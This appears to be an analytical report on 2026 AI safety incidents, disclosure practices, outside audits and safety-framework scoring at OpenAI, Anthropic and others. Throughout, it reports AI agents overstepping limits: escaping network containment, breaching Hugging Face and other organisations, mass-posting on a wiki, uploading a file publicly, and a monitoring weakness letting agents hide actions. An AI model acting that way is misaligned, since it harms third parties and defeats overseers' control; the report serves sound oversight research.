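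Under OpenAI's stated targets, a response should now take roughly an hour. Staff should be notified within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and can then stop the model's output within 35 seconds. Control Room speeds up only this last step, but it also makes the stop more reliable because it doesn't depend on each research team's own code.

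An outsider can't tell how much of the August plan OpenAI has carried out. The technical report lists many measures under "Changes made" but describes several of them as work in progress. For incident response, OpenAI said it was developing rules on what staff must escalate and would specify which teams must take part. It also planned to clarify who may pause work or approve restarting it. These are the corrections that address what went wrong on 27 June. Later announcements, such as Control Room, show progress on some of the technical measures.

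The first public test was the lapse of 20 September, 25 days after the report. Whether it was a recurrence depends on how one defines the problem, because the technical flaw was new but a model had again got round network restrictions meant to contain it. It seems fair to count it as a recurrence, since OpenAI's plan aimed to contain models even when one barrier failed.

The response was much stronger than in June, when staff let a single test continue. An 11-day halt is a significant delay for a company competing with other developers. OpenAI also reported the lapse within about five days, according to Press Trust of India. This suggests that OpenAI had improved its response more than its prevention, though one later lapse isn't enough to be sure.

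### Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The oldest case may therefore have been three to four months old. That interval includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the breaches and the time it took to tell the public. Better monitoring would shorten the delay in noticing, but only a rule or a change of attitude would shorten the delay in disclosure.

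In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had responded by halting external cyber evaluations, pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and moving about 150 engineers. Moving that many engineers is a substantial correction because it is hard to fake and sets back other projects. Halting tests of whether models can hack removes the immediate danger from those tests, but it also makes it harder for a developer to learn what its next model can do. OpenAI faced the same trade-off when it disabled the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach.

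The two companies' problems also had somewhat different causes. If staff configured a test wrongly, a second person could catch the mistake by checking the settings before each run. That would have helped less at OpenAI, where the agents exploited flaws in the store that nobody knew about. OpenAI needed several independent barriers and a willingness to stop early. But both companies had relied on a test environment being closed without adequately checking that it was.

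OpenAI was slower to notify those affected in a case involving a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance programme. It learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later depending on when in August it found out. It had told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection. One possible reason is that OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to cancel stolen passwords but had no similar need to contact the government. If so, its speed with Hugging Face in July is weak evidence of a good notification process. The FAA's 2023 proposal would have required a company that finds a hazard to tell the organisation best placed to deal with it.

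### When developers disclose incidents

Until September 2026, OpenAI had no published standard for disclosing AI misbehaviour that fell short of a security breach. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* that OpenAI officials had known about the activity and chosen not to disclose it. The company said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also conceded that it was "past time" to define standards, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

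The second part of OpenAI's explanation is more worrying, because an incident that resembles one the company already knows about may mean the earlier correction did not work. A repeat can therefore be more informative than a new case.

OpenAI's disclosure framework, published on 16 September, covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to deployment. An incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI may also publish a report before fully correcting the behaviour. The wiki posts would probably qualify under these rules, which is an improvement.

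At OpenAI, staff report possible incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. For now, OpenAI decides which of its failures to publish. Aviation partly avoids this problem because its staff can report to NASA, which neither employs nor regulates them. No comparable body seems to collect reports from AI developers' staff.

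OpenAI published six incidents along with the framework and said they were neither a complete account nor a guide to how often such behaviour occurs. California's lawsuit refers to 80. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered one of the six on 9 August, another on 9 July and at least three on 25 May, which was 38, 69 and 114 days before publication. These delays mostly predate the framework, so they are a baseline for judging later reports.

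In one of the May cases, a model couldn't cite a file as its source, so it uploaded the file to the internet to make it citable. This appears to be the incident that The Indian Express dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to find it. The shared discovery date of 25 May suggests that staff found several cases while reviewing old records, which is useful but too late to prevent these incidents.

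The law sets a reporting deadline only for more serious cases. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition centres on physical harm and catastrophic risk, so it may well exclude posts on an abandoned wiki. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA's proposal would have widened the definition of a hazard to include conditions that could contribute to an incident, not only to an accident. For AI developers, only voluntary frameworks currently cover less serious events, and the message board of May 2026 would have looked like one of those events.

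### Indicators of a working loop

Four measures would show whether a developer's process for learning from incidents works, and the developer could report them without revealing how an attack was carried out or how a safeguard works.

| Indicator | What to measure | What the 2026 record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the behaviour until someone with the power to stop it understands what is happening | 9 days for the Hugging Face break-in, or 55 from the agents' first internet access through the store; probably about 7 months for the uploaded file |
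| Time to notify | From that understanding until the developer tells those affected | The same day for Hugging Face; 10 to 40 days for the Medicare portal |
| Corrective actions closed | Share of promised corrections that staff have finished and tested | Unknown |
| Recurrence | Whether the same kind of failure happens after the correction, and how soon | 62 days between OpenAI's recognition of the July breach and the lapse of 20 September |

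Detection times depend heavily on the choice of start and end points. If detection means the first alert, OpenAI detected the agents' behaviour on 27 June, before they had attacked Hugging Face, and its performance looks good. Detection should therefore count only when the information reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. Developers should publish their longest delays as well as the average, because finding nine incidents within an hour would do little to make up for one that went unnoticed for seven months.

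A company can easily inflate the share of corrections it reports as closed by counting ones it hasn't tested. Suppose it promises 20 corrections and marks 16 as finished, but has tested only 10 of them. It can report 80%, but the useful figure is the 50% it has tested. Even that figure could mislead if the untested corrections include an important one, such as the rule on who may stop a test. It would help if the company published a later test result for each correction and had internal auditors check a sample.

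Whether a failure recurs is the best guide to whether a correction worked, but what counts as a recurrence depends on how broadly the developer groups failures. OpenAI's September lapse counts if the category is "a model reaches the internet without permission", but not if it is "agents exploit Artifactory". Developers should define the categories before the next incident, because afterwards some technical difference will always make it look new. They should also record how much activity they monitored, because a company that doubles its monitoring may find more repeats even if its models misbehave no more often.

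## How far do outsiders check developers' safety claims?

Since GPT-4, outsiders have tested some frontier models before release, but they have rarely examined the companies that build them. Even after the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research reviewed only the week OpenAI had asked them to examine. Even a careful, honest outside check can leave most of a developer's safety claims unexamined.

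### A test of a model and an audit of a company

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean that an outsider with access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Most outside checks of frontier AI have been narrower tests of a single model.

The most obvious difference is scope. Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The same company may also have a research version that never refuses, agents with much broader permissions for its own staff, and a badly protected server holding its model weights. The tester's finding is true, but it is weak evidence about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one such part as representative of the whole. The finding can also go out of date as soon as the company gives the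 chatbot a new tool.

Avoiding such errors takes more access. A tester can often work through an API, the interface software uses to send a model questions and receive answers, but an auditor may need training logs, records of how the company uses its computers, notes on release decisions and interviews with staff.

A tester can report a score without deciding whether it is good enough, but an auditor needs a standard to judge against. The standard can be a law, common practice in the industry or the company's own policy. The company's policy is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to abuse, since a company with a vague policy will rarely breach it.

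The public gains more from an outside assessment when the assessor is independent and free to publish. An assessor who depends on the company for income or access may soften a finding even if nobody asks them to. A company that blocks publication of a damning report may still use it to improve, but outsiders will have no reason to change their view of the company.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute concerned with frontier AI auditing. In January 2026 he and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels rate how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

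| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors examine | Confidence | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | One system's dangerous abilities and stated safeguards | No glaring problem in that system, if the company's statements are true | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
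| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the insides of several systems; samples of logs; full safety cases; past incidents; staff from several departments | Whether the company's tests can be repeated, whether staff followed the release rules, and whether the audited model is the one in use | Conclusions rely mainly on evidence the auditors gathered | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
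| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Major decisions as they happen; the use of computing power; safety culture | The conclusion is very likely true | Sabotage of the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Whether the hardware and records are genuine | Enough to rely on even if the company tries hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

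AAL-2 auditors check samples, which can miss a lot. Suppose a company ran 400 research jobs last year and skipped a required safety check on four of them. If an auditor picks 40 jobs at random, the chance that she misses all four is

(360 × 359 × 358 × 357)/(400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.66,

or about two in three. At AAL-3 she could check all 400, and would probably notice if a major training run was missing from the list. Only AAL-4 is meant to find small jobs that the company has deliberately hidden.

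Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading developer, so the main obstacles are probably access, expertise and technology.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. This group could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. They don't consider the two highest levels feasible yet, but think AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began immediately.

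The paper places only the best practice of late 2025 at AAL-1. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as assessors, helped write the paper. They know the practical difficulties well, but their organisations would also gain from rules that gave auditors more access.

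### Short tests before release

The outside evaluators of GPT-4 never received the final version. By 2025 OpenAI was giving outsiders more access. In its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it wrote that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and final release candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that some assessors of GPT-5 tested it with and without safeguards, and that several could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

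OpenAI has also asked outsiders to review its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, the company tried to retrain it for dangerous tasks. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat this experiment, so the reviewers spent several weeks checking the procedure and suggesting changes. OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. This kind of review is efficient, but the reviewers have to trust that the company ran the experiment as described.

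Government institutes have found problems that developers missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's testers first thought that attackers could not exploit the weaknesses, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

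A common weakness of pre-release tests is that the company may change its safeguards after the testers have finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix, but the public had to take the company's word for it.

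Even evaluators with good access may need the developer's approval to publish. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access fits AAL-1 quite well. However, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which is good practice, but readers still can't tell whether the review changed anything important. Under OpenAI's sample contract terms from 2025, even the terms are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. Both are legitimate reasons, but neither obviously requires a communications team's approval.

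Standards for outside assessments are only starting to appear. Brundage and colleagues mention initial best practices from the Frontier Model Forum and the creation of the AI Evaluator Forum. The AI Evaluator Forum has since published a standard on the minimum conditions for an assessment.

### Assessors inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing the final model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every internal use or how staff respond to an alert. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine these things directly.

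METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial of this arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't say what it had redacted.

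This trial shows why what evaluators can see should be judged separately from what they can publish. The evaluators saw more than most testers do and found serious problems, but they could tell the public less than METR could after some ordinary tests.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of them gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but it should have a deadline.

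The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, also provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI describes its part as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls and, according to ITPro, presents its November agreements as support for that commitment. Checking safety controls is a narrower task than auditing a company, and it doesn't require employee-level access.

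### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that OpenAI seems to have acted before Anthropic, where the idea began.

| Assessor | What it can access | What it will publish | Who pays | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Relevant code and training data, reasoning from training runs, checkpoints, monitoring records, selected staff | Two reports, subject to redaction | Unclear | AAL-2, but on one question |
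| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear, though OpenAI expects public reports from the programme | Unclear | AAL-1, with deeper evidence on one run |
| Transluce | A few models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents | One report, on released models only, subject to redaction | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs | AAL-1 |
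| Goodfire | Internal signals from models during training | Some findings as the work progresses | Unclear | None |

OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer every assessor payment that did not depend on the result. Some assessors declined the payment, and Transluce has now done the same.

Apollo's assessment comes closest to AAL-2. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The project's length and the evidence from training and internal use fit AAL-2. But an AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions, and Apollo must keep to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility,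 but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

Transluce will have only six weeks to assess OpenAI, starting in early December, which fits AAL-1. Its access to safety case documents and transcripts from past training runs goes beyond what that level usually involves. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can still report which requests for more access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

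METR can decide what to look for within the chosen training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment's scope is narrower than METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, should be broader, but the two sides hadn't agreed on its scope as of November.

Goodfire may well examine the models' internals more deeply than the other three. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to correct problems. This is useful engineering, but it isn't an audit, because Goodfire has no safety claim to verify or standard to apply.

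The four projects together don't amount to an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI, which would have a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the overall conclusion. As thezvi points out, none of the assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce hopes to come closer in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when it expects to receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

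The rules on talking to staff are a particular weakness. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers wouldn't learn about the monitor. And if OpenAI hadn't approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo would have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with him, which might well deter him from talking.

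In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier.

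### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually set common standards through a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The best evidence of its status is OpenAI's statement on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly proposed such a body in July.

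SAFA's name and timetable come from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, who said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, still described it as a plan on 28 September. This evidence does not support accounts that treat SAFA as an existing institution.

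SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulatory body for brokers. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should meet their voluntary commitments, support outside testing before release, and accredit auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself, how it would divide work with CAISI or who could join. Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but if developers control SAFA, they will help choose both the standard and the auditors who judge whether they meet it.

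### Can the auditors be independent and competent?

Financial auditors can lose their independence when they earn most of their income from a few large clients, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples. There are far fewer frontier developers than listed companies, so AI auditors could easily become more dependent on each client than financial auditors are. An assessor that refuses payment, as Transluce has, still needs the developer's permission to assess it again.

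Outsiders' other ties to developers matter too. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026. Goodfire's managers preferred to sell its technology to several developers, which keeps it out of OpenAI's ownership but makes developers its customers. Anthropic had also invested $1 million in Goodfire. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, so it may have to judge methods it helped to test.

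In statements quoted by thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access despite Altman's promise. Former employees in a dispute with the company aren't neutral witnesses, but the published limits on access support their main complaint.

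Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. OpenAI already has protocols on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. Developers also have reason to fear that an evaluator might take secrets to a rival. Companies considering a merger manage a similar risk with "clean teams", who can see confidential documents but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A developer could therefore protect its secrets without choosing every employee an auditor may speak to.

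The shortage of auditors is harder to solve quickly. METR has taken part in most of the work described here, and its founder, Beth Barnes, was among those discussed as possible scientific advisers to SAFA. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and its partner had three people and six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Accreditation and shared teams of specialists could help the field grow, but a rush of inexperienced auditors would probably issue many certificates without providing much assurance.

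Weak evaluation methods also limit what auditors can conclude, especially when a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which makes those evaluations a poor guide to agents that work alone for hours. These weaknesses matter less when auditors check records of what people did, for example to see whether a manager approved a training run before it started. With enough access, auditors could therefore confirm fairly soon whether a developer follows its own procedures, but confirming that a model is aligned may have to wait for better tests.

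## How is maturity scored, and what do the scores show?

Few outside auditors have seen enough of one developer to rate its processes, let alone compare several, so existing ratings rely mostly on public evidence. Two of the most detailed are SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores what companies have written, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades a wider mix of documents, survey answers and reported events. Both place Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two, but they agree on little else.

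### How SaferAI turns a policy into a number

SaferAI's researchers assessed the twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. They judged each company on 65 criteria for good risk management, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They ignored system cards and research papers because they saw a framework as a continuing commitment, whereas a system card describes one model at one time.

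Each judgement has one of seven values. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% for increasing amounts of detail, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. A company that "may consider" something scores lower than one that will do it. The study gives a quotation and a reason for each score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with it. One researcher, not always the same one, made each first judgement, and two more reviewed it. The team then discussed the scores until few differences remained, which makes it hard to tell how much the raters disagreed at first.

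The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- *Risk identification* asks whether the company looks for both known and unknown hazards.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* asks how much risk it accepts and which test results require action.
- *Risk treatment* covers safeguards and the monitoring of whether they still work.
- *Risk governance* covers who decides, who may challenge the decision and who audits it.

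OpenAI's score for risk identification shows how the weights work. It has three components.

1. *Known risks* (weight 40%). OpenAI gets 75% for covering the main risks in the literature and 50% for explaining what it leaves out. The two count equally, so the result is 62.5%.
2. *Unknown risks* (weight 20%). OpenAI gets 0%, because its framework has no process for discovering new kinds of risk.
3. *Risk modelling* (weight 40%), which means working out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to harm. OpenAI gets 25% for publishing such models, 8.5% for its method and 25% for outside validation. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, this gives 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 25 = 18.4%.

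The dimension score is therefore

0.4 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18.4 ≈ 32.4,

which SaferAI rounds to 32%. This is the highest score of any company in this dimension, but 25 of the 32 points come from listing familiar risks and explaining the omissions. Someone who cared more about surprises than about lists would think much less of it.

### What the frameworks score

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
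|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
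| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

These scores are low partly because the criteria are deliberately demanding. SaferAI calls them an aspirational benchmark, and other industries took decades to develop the practices they cover. Anthropic's score of 34% means that the raters judged its policy to contain about a third of what they would like a policy to contain, not that Anthropic has a third of its risks under control.

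METR's comparison found all nine of its elements in the frameworks of six companies, but SaferAI scores the same six companies between 18% and 34%. METR mostly recorded whether a framework had a given element, while SaferAI also assessed how detailed and firm the commitment was. A framework with all nine elements can therefore still score low if it leaves most of the important decisions open.

The gaps are easiest to recognise in governance. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, but the median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%. Only Anthropic describes such a post in detail, and it scores 75%. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI and Meta, score 0% for internal audit, and the best score is Microsoft's 50%. Only G42 describes a full risk committee at management level, and only OpenAI and Naver give a board committee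 a clear role. In terms of the four stages, most frameworks *define* who makes decisions but omit the checks that a *managed* process needs.

Every company scores 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This is probably unsurprising, since developers could redact many recent assessments.

The analysis scores are low for a different reason. No company has published anything like a complete statement of risk tolerance, which would give both the severity of a harm and its highest acceptable probability. SaferAI's example is a chance below 1% a year of more than $500 million in economic damage. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI sets a figure for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Neither states an acceptable probability. Suppose one set of safeguards would reduce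 the yearly chance of such a disaster from 5% to 1%, and a more expensive set would reduce it to 0.1%. A company could not tell from either framework whether the cheaper set was good enough.

Companies also score badly on looking for unforeseen hazards before release. Nine of the twelve score 0%, and the other three score 10% or less. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework had a workstream for identifying new categories of risk, so the low scores aren't because the idea is new. That workstream doesn't appear in the version that SaferAI scored.

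In risk treatment, the median score for measures against loss of control, meaning a model that escapes human direction, is 6%. For these measures, the frameworks mostly describe research that the companies intend to do. That may accurately reflect the state of the field, since nobody has a proven method, but it gives outsiders very little to assess.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculates a "peer ceiling" to show what companies already know how to promise. For each criterion, it takes the highest score any company achieved, then combines those scores using the usual weights. A simplified example has three invented companies and three criteria of equal weight.

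| | Testing schedule | Risk officer | Internal audit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Company B | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Company C | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| *Best in each column* | 90% | 75% | 50% | 72% |

In a hypothetical example, the median company scores 25%, but a company that combined Company A's testing schedule, Company B's risk officer and Company C's internal audit would score 72%. In the real study, the median is 18% and combining the best existing practices would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting what other companies already do.

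The ceiling is good evidence against a company's claim that a commitment is impossible, because another company has already made that commitment. It is weaker evidence that one company could make all of them at once. Some commitments may only suit certain kinds of firm, and some partly substitute for each other. For example, OpenAI scores 90% for its advisory committee and 0% for a risk officer, while Anthropic scores 10% and 75%. A company with both would score higher, but it is less clear that it would make better decisions.

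The ceiling is also biased upward. If a rater gives 50% where 25% would have been fairer, the mistake barely affects an average, but it may well become the highest score in its column. Adding a thirteenth company could raise the ceiling but never lower it. The true figure for what companies have committed to is therefore probably somewhat below 54%.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The leaders may have something to learn from companies such as Amazon and G42. Another explanation, SaferAI suggests, is that ambitious promises are easy for a company that faces little pressure to carry them out. G42's scores are also harder to interpret because SaferAI, as the study discloses, helped to write the G42 framework that it ranked third.

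The gap between the median score and the ceiling is 55 percentage points in governance (20% to 75%) but only 22 points in analysis and evaluation (17% to 39%). SaferAI interprets this to mean that good governance practices exist but companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods of measuring AI risk may not exist yet. This seems right, because a company could appoint a risk officer next month but may not have a reliable way to estimate the probability that its next model will cause a disaster.

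### The AI Safety Index over time

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published its index four times. For the latest edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain they reviewed, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain averages.

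The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. The summer 2025 edition revised the indicators, so the comparison below starts there and continues with the winter 2025 edition, from December, and the summer 2026 edition, from July.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | +0.18 |
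| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | -0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | +0.10 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | – |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | – |
| *Indicators* | 33 | 35 | 37 | |
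| *Reviewers* | 6 | 8 | 7 | |

Letter grades are a poor guide to change. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03 and crossed the boundary at 2.3. (The 2026 report gives it a C in the table and a C+ in the text.) Letter grades also hide differences between companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. But OpenAI's score was 0.27 higher, which is more than Google DeepMind gained in a year.

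The scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the companies, such as a change of reviewers. Three of the seven reviewers in 2026 were not on the summer 2025 panel. If those three graded half a point lower than the other four, every company's score would fall by 3/7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21.

The choice of indicators also affects scores. In 2026 the Institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the current harms domain, which now has nine. If a company earns 2.0 on the other seven and 0 on the new ones, and reviewers weight all nine equally, its grade for the domain falls by 2.0 × 2/9 ≈ 0.44, and its overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.07.

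Together these effects come to about 0.3, but this is only a rough estimate. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers differ. The estimate also leaves out earlier changes, such as the increase in information-sharing indicators from six to ten in winter 2025, so the true margin could be larger.

By this standard, only xAI's fall over the year is clearly too large to be a product of the method. The gains of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai are all below 0.3. They may still be partly real, because a more generous panel would probably also have raised Anthropic's score, which hardly changed. But the index alone is not enough evidence that safety practices at these companies improved.

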